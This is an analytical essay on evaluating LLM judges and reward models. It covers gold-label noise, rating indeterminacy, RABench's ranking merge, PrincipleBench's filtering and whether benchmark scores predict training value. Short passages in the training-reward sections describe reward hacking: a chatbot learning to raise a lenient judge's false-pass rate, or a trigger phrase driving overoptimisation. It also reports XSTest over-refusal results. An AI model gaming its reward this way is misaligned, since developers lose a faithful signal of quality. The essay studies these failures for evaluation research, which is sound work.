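A criterion can also be too ambiguous or vague to have one right answer, which *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls indeterminacy. Suppose a rubric item is "avoids stereotypes" and a story includes a grandmother who knits. Careful readers may disagree about whether the story passes, so whichever label the benchmark uses, it would score a defensible verdict as an error.

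A label can be right for a reason other than the criterion. Suppose the principle asks for a friendly tone. One answer is friendly and gives the right bus times, and the other is curt and gives the wrong ones. An annotator who noticed only the bus times would still choose the friendly answer. The label is correct, but the pair cannot be used to test whether a judge considered tone.

Wrong labels and vague criteria lower the highest score a good judge can reach, while pairs like the one about buses raise the score of a judge that never sees the criterion. Either can considerably change what a result means. RewardAnything's corrected score on RABench is 0.44 if a perfect judge would score 100%, but it would be 0.64 if wrong labels limited a perfect judge to 90%.

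### LLMBar's 80 pairs

Zeng and colleagues measured human agreement on a random sample of 80 of LLMBar's 419 pairs. Two of the paper's authors judged each pair. Those who had curated the benchmark did not take part because they knew the labels. The two annotators agreed on 18 of 20 Natural pairs and 57 of 60 Adversarial pairs, or 94% overall.

The sample is small, so the true rate could be somewhat different. With agreement p on n pairs and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

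$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives a range of 86% to 97% for the whole set and 70% to 97% for the Natural pairs alone. The Natural range is so wide that the lower agreement on Natural than on Adversarial pairs is only weak evidence of a real difference.

Even the lowest estimate of agreement for the whole set is well above the 66% reported for AlpacaFarm. But the annotators were colleagues of the people who built the benchmark, and they probably knew that the more attractive answer was often the wrong one. Crowdworkers without that knowledge might agree less often.

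The 94% is also the annotators' rate of agreement with each other, not with the gold labels. Two people who each pick the right answer 97% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on about 94% of pairs. A judge could therefore score higher than 94% if the labels are right. The accuracy of the labels matters more now than it did in 2023, because GLM-5.1 scores 90.0%. It disagrees with the labels on only about 42 pairs, which experts could recheck in an afternoon.

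### Merging four rankings on RABench

The program that merges the four AI judges' rankings for RABench goes through the rankings one at a time and keeps the longest sequence of answers that at least three judges' scores support. It then adds the remaining answers at the end, in the order given by the judge whose ranking supplied that sequence, and uses that judge's scores for the whole list.

Suppose the judges give these scores to four answers:

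| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

All four judges agree on the order A, B, C but split evenly over D. Because their rankings share that sequence, the program keeps the first one it processes, Judge 1's. It puts D last in the gold ranking but gives it Judge 1's score of 5, the highest in the list. Whether A or D counts as better then depends on whether a later step uses the ranking or the scores. If the program had started with Judge 3, D would still have been last, but with a score of 1.

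Equal scores count as support for either order. If all four judges give two answers a 4, the program treats the source judge's order as fully supported, although none of them scored one answer above the other. Ties must be common with a five-point scale, since even a judge that spreads ten answers evenly over the five scores ties five of the 45 pairs. The problem would be smaller if Yu and colleagues excluded pairs with equal gold scores from their count of 31,806. That could also explain why a list of ten answers yields about 32 pairs instead of 45, even if no answers are missing.

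Yu and colleagues write that three of the four judges must support every pair in the sequence, but their printed algorithm checks only neighbouring answers. If the judges rank the answers A-B-C-D, B-C-D-A, C-D-A-B and D-A-B-C, three of them put A above B, three put B above C, and three put C above D. The printed algorithm therefore accepts A-B-C-D in full, even though three judges put D above A. Such cycles are probably rare, and the program Yu and colleagues ran may follow the text.

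### Judges scored on labels they helped to set

GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were three of the four labelling judges, which gave them an advantage on the benchmark. The advantage should be largest on pairs that are hard to separate. Suppose the judges' preferences on such a pair are independent coin flips, each judge is the source equally often, and each repeats its earlier verdict when tested. If the label follows the source judge, a labelling judge matches it with probability

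$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot 1 + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = 62.5\%$$

A judge that had no part in the labelling would match the gold label on such a pair half the time. If a tenth of the pairs were like this, the labelling judges would gain 1.25 points, about twice GPT-4.1's lead over RewardAnything. RewardAnything also had an advantage from its training labels.

The published scores cannot show how much judges benefit from having helped to set the labels, because all three large general models in the results were labelling judges and the other two general models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 Nano, are much smaller. Gemini's low score shows only that helping to set the labels does not guarantee a good result. The labelling judges may also have ranked some of their own answers, because three of them appear in the paper's list of models used in the experiments.

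Yu and colleagues could largely remove this problem without new annotation by scoring each labelling judge, including GPT-4.1, against labels rebuilt from the other three judges' verdicts.

### What RABench's human check could catch

The two people who checked the merged rankings agreed on 89% of them, with a kappa of 0.57, which implies that they would agree on about 74% by chance. If both accepted the same share a of the rankings, chance agreement is a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.74 when a is about 0.85. Most of the 89% agreement is therefore what would be expected by chance from two people who each accept about 85% of the rankings.

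Kappa also gives a rough estimate of how many faulty rankings the checkers missed. The figures imply that about 10% of the rankings were rejected by both checkers and another 11% by only one. When one checker rejected a ranking, the other also rejected it about 63% of the time. If the checkers worked independently and rejected only faulty rankings, each caught about 63% of the faulty ones, and about 13% got past both. About 4% of the rankings in the final benchmark would then be faulty.

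The true share could be higher, because both people are likely to miss a subtle fault. The checkers also judged a proposed order instead of ranking the answers themselves. With eight to ten answers in a list, a person might accept an order that looks broadly right even if several pairs are reversed.

### Unanimous labels on PrincipleBench

PrincipleBench's rule that all three human annotators must agree removes most careless errors, but it also removes many difficult cases.

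Suppose exactly one answer in every pair meets the principle, and three annotators label each answer independently. Half of the pairs are easy, and each annotator labels an answer correctly 98% of the time. The other half are hard, and each annotator is correct 70% of the time. If a pair is kept only when all three annotators agree that one answer meets the principle and the other does not, 89% of the easy pairs remain but only 12% of the hard ones. Fewer than 1% of the remaining hard pairs have reversed labels, compared with about 7% if majority vote decided the labels. But hard pairs fall from half of the set to 12%.

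| Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs | Score on all pairs | Score after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 98% | 50% | 74% | 92% |

The filter raises both judges' scores and shrinks the gap between them from 10 points to about 2. The real proportions may be different, but a similar effect could have shrunk the gap on PrincipleBench, where NVIDIA's scalar principle model beat the comparable model without principles by only ten pairs. When everyone agrees on a case, one answer is often plainly worse, so a model may not need the principle to get it right.

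Wang and colleagues filtered their training data similarly, keeping a principle only if every annotator had raised something close to it in their written feedback. This reduced about 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. Their models therefore learned mainly from qualities that several people noticed independently, and the benchmark tests qualities on which people agreed.

Keeping the contested cases as a separate set, with the annotators' votes attached, would show how models do on them. Accuracy would not suit that set, though, because a 2-to-1 vote may come from one annotator's mistake or from a question with two reasonable answers.

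### Items with no single right verdict

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that many rating tasks are of the second kind. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on cultural context, and whether an answer is helpful can depend on how much detail the reader wants. Researchers usually make each rater choose one option, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice, and treat the most common choice as the gold label. The paper compares forced choice with asking each rater for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable.

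For a yes-or-no question, the possible response sets are "yes", "no" and "both". Let θ be the shares of raters who hold each of these views. Guerdan and colleagues describe the forced choices O as

$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

The matrix E represents careless errors, and F gives the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each option. Raters with different views can produce the same O. For example, forced choices split evenly if half of the raters accept only "yes" and half accept only "no", but also if every rater accepts both and picks at random. A judge that answers "yes" contradicts half of the raters in the first case and none in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without careless errors, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task has a separate option for each possible set.

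Forced choice can also make a judge look wrong when it accepts the same answers as the raters. Suppose 30% of raters accept only "yes", 30% accept only "no", and 40% accept both. If people in the last group choose "yes" a fifth of the time, 38% of all raters choose "yes", so the gold label is "no". Suppose an AI judge, run repeatedly, accepts these answers in the same proportions but chooses "yes" four fifths of the time when it accepts both. It then answers "yes" in 62% of runs and is marked wrong.

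Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences in simulations and on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity. The available data grouped "not toxic" and "hard to say" ratings together, so the researchers had to assume how many of those raters would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often a judge and the raters put a comment on the same side of a 50% threshold.

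| Share assumed to accept "toxic" as well | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 68% | 55% | 42% |
| Mistral Small | 6% | 26% | 52% | 84% | 100% |

Choosing the judge that most often matches the raters' majority always selects Claude, which at 30% is 34% worse in relative terms than Mistral Small. But the comparison depends heavily on the assumption, since the same Mistral Small verdicts go from nearly always wrong to always right in the table. Mistral Small most likely calls almost every comment toxic, which looks right only if nearly every comment counts as toxic. Ambiguous labels can therefore change which judge looks best, but this example doesn't show that Mistral Small is the better judge.

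The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, has broader evidence, from 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual method chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, though the typical loss may be much smaller.

Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting response sets, or adding a "maybe" option that raters must choose when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. When only forced-choice ratings are available, they recommend comparing the full spread of human and AI ratings instead of the most common answers. They also recommend collecting more ratings per item. In their simulations, going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement did. One rating per item with a "maybe" option worked about as well as three without it.

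TradeoffBench requires judges to call a pair undetermined when the criteria do not settle it. A benchmark with human labels could let annotators mark either answer as defensible, and count a verdict as wrong only if few annotators would accept it.

### Whether sharper criteria remove the problem

One reply is that the writers of a vague criterion can refine it until experts agree. For example, they could change "concise" to "under 50 words", which would leave hardly any disagreement.

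The agreement among human annotators is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of the criterion's wording. LLMBar's annotators agreed far more often than AlpacaFarm's, but Zeng and colleagues had narrowed the criterion and also discarded pairs without a clear winner. RuVerBench's annotators also agreed on most items, but only after the ambiguous ones had been removed. A direct test would have the same experts judge the same cases under the original and rewritten criteria, without discarding any.

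PReMISE, the rubric audit by Roy and colleagues, uses AI judges as an indirect test. It checks whether a rubric is well formed, whether judges apply it consistently, whether it helps predict human preferences, and whether an answer can score high while violating the rubric's intent. For the last check, one model writes answers designed to exploit a criterion and another scores them. A third model, which does not see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring answer violates the criterion.

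Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Roy and colleagues compared their rubrics with those from five other methods. Four of these (Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ) derive criteria from preference data, and the fifth, AgentEval, derives them from a task description.

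| Rubrics | Form, out of 5 | Agreement (alpha) | Successful exploits | Human preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 44% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, original | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, edited with a limit on lost agreement | 4.39 | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |
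| PReMISE, edited without that limit | 4.45 | 0.49 | 30% | 64.8% |

The score for form covers whether each criterion measures one thing, has a clear scope and gives concrete conditions for high and low scores. CritiQ's rubrics score much higher on form than AutoRule's, but judges agree less when they use CritiQ's. Editing the PReMISE rubrics also improved their form without improving agreement. The edits split criteria into parts, limited when they apply, or listed qualities that should not earn points. These edits were meant to prevent exploits, so edits aimed at agreement might improve it more.

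Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict, since three judges who all reward the same trick will have a high alpha. Judges agree with each other about equally often when using AgentEval's rubrics and Inverse CAI's, but exploits succeed much more often against Inverse CAI's. Auto-Rubric has the lowest agreement and predicts human preferences best, though its criteria apply to only 3% of prompts, so it is hard to compare with the others. The exploit rates are approximate, because in a calibration test human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the third model reported.

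Making a criterion more precise can also change what it measures. If a request for an answer without padding is turned into a 50-word limit, experts will agree that a 51-word answer fails, even if every word is useful, and that a 49-word answer full of padding passes. The new labels are more reliable but less faithful to the request.

Researchers testing whether a stated criterion decides a judge's verdict can choose criteria that leave little to interpret, such as word limits and required facts, and reverse them between pairs. But in everyday use, many developers also need judges to apply criteria such as "respectful" or "appropriate for a child". Precise definitions can settle some of those cases, but a fair test has to accept more than one verdict for the rest.

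## Whether benchmark scores predict value as a reward in training

Even with perfect gold labels, a benchmark measures only how a model judges a fixed set of answers. During training, the answers change in response to the model's judgments.

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to answer concisely and trains it on rewards from the judge that scored highest on a benchmark of concision. The developer assumes that the judge ranked the benchmark's answers by concision and not by something that tends to accompany it. The judge must also rank the chatbot's own answers by concision, and keep doing so as training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the judge scores highly. The training must then lead the chatbot to give concise answers to real users. The benchmarks covered so far test how a judge ranks benchmark answers, and a model that is not given the criterion can score well on several of them.

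### Judging the chatbot's own answers

Benchmark pairs often contrast a good answer with a clearly worse one. One chatbot's answers to one prompt are usually more alike, so they are harder to rank. Suppose the answers vary in how well they meet the criterion with a standard deviation of σ_S, and the judge's score adds a random error with a standard deviation of σ_e. If both follow normal distributions, the judge orders a random pair correctly with probability

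$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_e}$$

The judge is right on 85% of pairs if the spread of the answers is twice its error, 75% if the two are equal, and 65% if the spread is half its error. The same judge could therefore score 85% on a benchmark and 65% on the chatbot's answers, and its accuracy would fall further as training made those answers more alike. IF-RewardBench and the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2 come closer to training conditions, because one model wrote all the answers to each prompt.

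The chatbot may also phrase things in ways that the benchmark did not include. In *reWordBench* (2025), small changes to the input made leading reward models much less accurate, sometimes well below chance. A reward model trained to give similar scores to paraphrases lost roughly half as much accuracy on Chat Hard. A language model aligned using this reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with one aligned using an ordinary reward model. This is some evidence that robustness on a test set carries over to training, although 59% is the best case and 50% would mean no difference.

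### Random and systematic errors

Some judging errors do little harm. Let q be the probability that the chatbot's answer meets a rubric item, f the probability that the judge passes an answer that fails the item, and m the probability that it fails an answer that meets it. The average reward is

$$q(1-m) + (1-q)f = f + (1-m-f)\,q$$

The judge's balanced accuracy is 1 − (m + f)/2, so the factor in front of q equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For a judge with 79% balanced accuracy, about the median for coding sessions on RuVerBench, the factor is 0.58, so the reward rises 58% as fast as it would with a perfect judge. This weakens the training signal, but the chatbot still gets the most reward by meeting the item.

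This result depends on f and m staying constant, but the chatbot may learn to raise f. For example, a chatbot trained with one of the lenient judges from RuVerBench could learn to supply only partial evidence, which is easier to produce. The judge would then pass more and more bad answers, and the judge's benchmark score would no longer describe its accuracy.

Mehta and colleagues warn that a careless rubric can give partial credit to confidently wrong answers, or reward following the user's wording over what the user meant. In their example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A literal rubric rewards lists of beginner vocabulary, so training on it teaches the chatbot to ignore the evidence that the user is advanced. A benchmark that tests whether judges follow their criteria would not catch this, because the judge may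 be applying the rubric perfectly.

A benchmark can also miss rare errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge give full marks. A benchmark of 500 pairs contains about one such answer, which changes the judge's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Training on 2,000 prompts with eight answers each produces about 16 such answers on the first pass, and every undeserved reward makes the phrase more common. Researchers call the result overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for stops improving or falls, as happened in AlpacaFarm.

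Best-of-n selection is a milder test, because it only chooses among answers that the chatbot already writes. Its drift from the original chatbot, measured in the same way as PPO's penalty, is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This limit is 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The phrase from the example would appear on 1.6% of prompts with 16 answers and on 63% with 1,000. A judge can therefore work well for choosing the best of 16 and still fail as a reward in long training.

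### The size of the rewards

Benchmark accuracy depends only on the order of a model's scores, but training also depends on their size. GRPO, the training method behind RewardAnything, gives each answer a grade relative to the other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes an answer more likely if its grade is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, a judge might estimate the probability that each of four answers satisfies a principle. A developer could use those probabilities as rewards, or use ln P(Yes) − ln P(No), as NVIDIA's principle models do.

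| Judge's probability of "Yes" | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade if the reward is the probability | −1.61 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| Grade if the reward is NVIDIA's formula | −1.23 | −0.39 | 0.09 | 1.53 |

Both rewards rank the answers identically, so they would get the same accuracy on any benchmark. But one reward discourages the answer at 80%, while the other has almost no effect on it. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, answers below 1% or above 99% had more than three times the average influence on training with NVIDIA's formula, compared with just under twice the average with plain probabilities. They expect this extra influence to help, but it also means that a judge's most confident mistakes harm training the most.

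A reward model can even rank every answer correctly and still train a chatbot slowly. Suppose the chatbot gives answer i with probability π_i, and training adjusts the underlying scores z_i that determine those probabilities. If J is the average reward, the effect of raising z_i is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J), \qquad \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}\right)^2 \le \sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i - J)^2$$

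The right-hand side of the inequality is the variance of the reward. If the likely answers all get nearly the same reward, no small change to the chatbot raises the average reward much, so training makes slow progress. Yu and colleagues, citing 2025 papers by Razin and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, also argue that a good reward model needs enough variance in its rewards as well as accuracy.

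However, variance is hard to compare between models because their scales differ. RewardAnything scores answers from 1 to 5, while a scalar model's scale is arbitrary. On RABench, the scalar Skywork model's scores had a variance of 123, compared with 1.5 for RewardAnything, although Skywork ordered far fewer pairs correctly. GRPO removes differences of scale when it divides by s. As a result, even if all four answers are equally concise, tiny differences in the judge's scores still produce positive and negative grades, and the chatbot may learn from noise.

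Detailed rubrics help produce meaningful differences in reward. Mehta and colleagues point out that an answer that meets 28 of 30 rubric items gets a higher reward than one that meets 15, even though both would fail an all-or-nothing test.

### RewardAnything's case study

Yu and colleagues tested their reward model, RewardAnything, in training as well as on benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from a safety dataset, using RewardAnything as the only source of reward. They gave RewardAnything a single principle, which put safety first but discouraged refusals of harmless requests. After safety, the principle gave equal weight to warmth, appropriate humour and real helpfulness. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same prompts with a Skywork scalar reward model.

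Yu and colleagues tested the chatbots on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that a chatbot should answer and 200 similar but unsafe ones that it should refuse. They report that the chatbot trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe prompts than either the original or the Skywork-trained version. It still refused most unsafe requests, but more of its refusals showed empathy and offered alternatives. They also had GPT-4.1 compare the chatbots' general writing on MT-Bench, and report that the RewardAnything version did significantly better than both others.

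XSTest directly measures part of what the principle requires, while MT-Bench does not. The published example gives a rough idea of how well the chatbot trained with RewardAnything follows the rest of the principle. When asked how to slash an ex's tires, it acknowledges the user's anger, explains the consequences and recommends professional help, in about 125 words. The original Qwen3-8B refuses and suggests talking to a friend or counsellor in about 65 words, and the Skywork version refuses in 40 without offering help. The RewardAnything chatbot's answer is warmer than the other two but has no humour, which was as important as warmth under the principle. If its answers to other prompts are also longer, their length may have raised its MT-Bench score.

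Yu and colleagues chose the Skywork model because it led the safety part of RM-Bench, with 96.0% compared with RewardAnything's 90.2%. The training result put the two reward models in the opposite order. On RABench's safety prompts, the order matched the training result, with 84.4% for RewardAnything and 67.6% for Skywork. But this is little evidence that RABench predicts training results, because a benchmark with no predictive value would put two models in the right order half the time.

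The reward models also differ in type and training, and perhaps in whether they received the principle. If Skywork scored the answers without it, there was no particular reason to expect its chatbot to become warmer. A useful control would be a third chatbot trained with RewardAnything and the principle "Good responses are preferred." If that chatbot became just as warm and refused just as few safe prompts, the detailed principle would account for little of the improvement.

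### NVIDIA's experiment

Wang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-32B twice, once with rewards from NVIDIA's generative principle model and once with rewards from the Bradley-Terry model. Qwen3-32B wrote four answers to each prompt. The generative model scored them by a principle taken from human feedback on that prompt, while the Bradley-Terry model gave a general score.

| Reward model used | Its PrincipleBench score | Chatbot's MT-Bench score | Chatbot's Arena Hard v2 score | Chatbot's WildBench score |
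|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-32B) | not applicable | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| Generative, with principles | 83.8% | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, no principles | 89.5% | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.4 |

Arena Hard v2 has 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and maths, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each answer with one from OpenAI's o3-mini. The 95% intervals for the two trained chatbots, 54.0 to 57.0 and 46.1 to 49.2, do not overlap, but they do not measure how much the scores would vary if Wang and colleagues repeated the training.

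The reward model with the lower PrincipleBench score produced the better chatbot, so a higher score does not guarantee better general performance after training. The result leaves open whether following criteria matters, because the Bradley-Terry model's 89.5% measured its generic preference. It also leaves open whether PrincipleBench predicts adherence, because all three final tests measured general quality.

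The reward models also differ in much more than principles. The generative one writes out its reasoning and took 17 times as much compute to train. It also clearly beat the Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the two benchmarks of correctness. The simplest explanation for the Arena Hard result is that the generative model was better at recognising correct code and maths, but the WildBench results suggest that this explanation is only a partial one. The chatbot trained with the generative model gained 4.7 points on data analysis and maths, but also 3.1 on creative tasks and only 1.4 on coding.

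Style could have contributed too. Arena Hard has an optional correction for length and formatting, but Wang and colleagues did not use it because the corrected scores depended on which other models' judgments were stored on the computer. Without that correction, a chatbot may gain points for the style of its answers.

The chatbot in this experiment never saw the principles, so training pushes it towards answers with a high average reward across the principles that tend to accompany each kind of prompt, much like the average that defines generic preference. Even if the reward model follows each principle separately, the chatbot can't learn to be brief for one user and thorough for another unless their prompts reveal the difference. Wang and colleagues could check adherence by testing whether answers became clearer on prompts whose principle was clarity and more complete on prompts whose principle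 was completeness.

### Training with the scalar principle model

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues used their scalar principle model to train Llama 3.3 70B. Its Arena Hard score rose from 5.7 to 11.9, its MT-Bench score from 8.29 to 9.17 and its WildBench score from 52.5 to 59.2. They note that these final scores are well below the Qwen chatbot's, and suggest that the generative model's reasoning made it better suited to training a reasoning model such as Qwen.

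The comparison cannot support that explanation, because Llama started 38 points behind Qwen on Arena Hard. The size of the improvement is more informative, but a gain from 5.7 to 11.9 is hard to compare with one from 44.0 to 55.6. If each score is treated as a share p of comparisons won, ln(p/(1 − p)) converts it to the scale used by the Bradley-Terry formula. On that scale, Llama gained 0.80 with the scalar principle model, while Qwen gained 0.47 with the generative one and 0.14 with the Bradley-Terry model. Llama also gained more than either Qwen chatbot on the other two tests.

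These figures give no reason to think the scalar model is a worse source of reward, but they don't show that it is better, since a weaker chatbot may be easier to improve. A fairer test would train the same chatbot separately with the scalar principle model and the closely matched Bradley-Terry model, but the appendix has no Bradley-Terry run for Llama.

### Training on expert rubrics

Mehta and colleagues provide more direct evidence that rewarding stated criteria can make a chatbot satisfy them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written rubric items. The main part of the reward was the share of required items that an AI judge marked as met, and separate terms covered bonus and penalty items.

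On new prompts of the same kind, the small model's share of items met rose by 15.5 points, to within half a point of a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size that had not received this training. The small model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, two instruction-following benchmarks not used in training. These tests measure whether answers meet specific requirements, which the NVIDIA experiment did not.

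The gains on outside benchmarks make it less likely that the model learned only to exploit the training judge. They don't rule it out, because those benchmarks also use rubrics, and any AI judges that grade them may share the training judge's weaknesses. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the value of expert rubrics. Even if the gains are real, they show only that one judge and one kind of rubric work, not that a judge with a higher benchmark score would work better.

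### Correlations across many reward models

Testing whether benchmark scores predict value as a reward requires comparing many judges. *RewardBench 2* describes its scores as highly correlated with performance in later use. Fudan NLP Lab, a research group in China, aligned language models using a set of reward models and found that the results correlated positively with the reward models' scores on RMB, the lab's own benchmark. Yu and colleagues cite PPE, a benchmark that links reward models' scores to human preferences after training. On IF-RewardBench, higher-scoring judges tend to choose better among new answers.

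Such studies are much better evidence of prediction than a comparison of two models, but they don't separate criterion-following from general ability. Suppose a model's general ability correlates at 0.8 with its benchmark score and at 0.8 with the quality of the chatbot it is used to train, and nothing else links the score to the chatbot's quality. The score will then correlate with the chatbot's quality at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if following the criterion contributes nothing. That correlation is still useful to a developer who wants a generally better chatbot, but of little use to one who wants a chatbot to satisfy an unusual criterion.

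The number of reward models also matters. With eight, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.96. With 20, the interval is about 0.55 to 0.92.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies takes many judges, uses each to train a separate chatbot on the same stated criterion, and then independently measures how well the chatbots follow it. A good criterion for such a study would conflict with generic preference and be easy to check, such as answering in under 60 words without leaving out essential information. A program could count the words, and people who don't know which judge trained the chatbot could check whether essential information is missing.

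Researchers could train copies of the same chatbot with 20 different judges, using the same prompts and the same limit on drift. They would then repeat the training with the criterion removed from each judge's prompt. If a chatbot meets the criterion in 70% of answers when the judge is given it and 45% when the judge is not, the criterion is responsible for 25 points. A benchmark of criterion-following should predict that difference. The researchers could compare how well three measures predict it: ordinary accuracy, the corrected score, and the share of reversal pairs the judge gets right under both criteria. Reversal pairs seem the most promising, because a judge that never changes its verdict cannot get any of them right.

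The computing time required is a serious obstacle. NVIDIA's training run for Qwen3-32B took 864 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, so 40 runs of that size would take about 35,000 machine-hours. Training a smaller chatbot would take less computing time, and best-of-n selection would take far less. The researchers could generate 64 answers to each prompt once, then have all 20 judges choose from the same answers with and without the criterion. This would test whether the judges can apply the criterion to a chatbot's own answers, but not whether they remain reliable throughout a long training run. To test that, the researchers could do full training runs with only a few judges whose benchmark scores and best-of-n results disagree.
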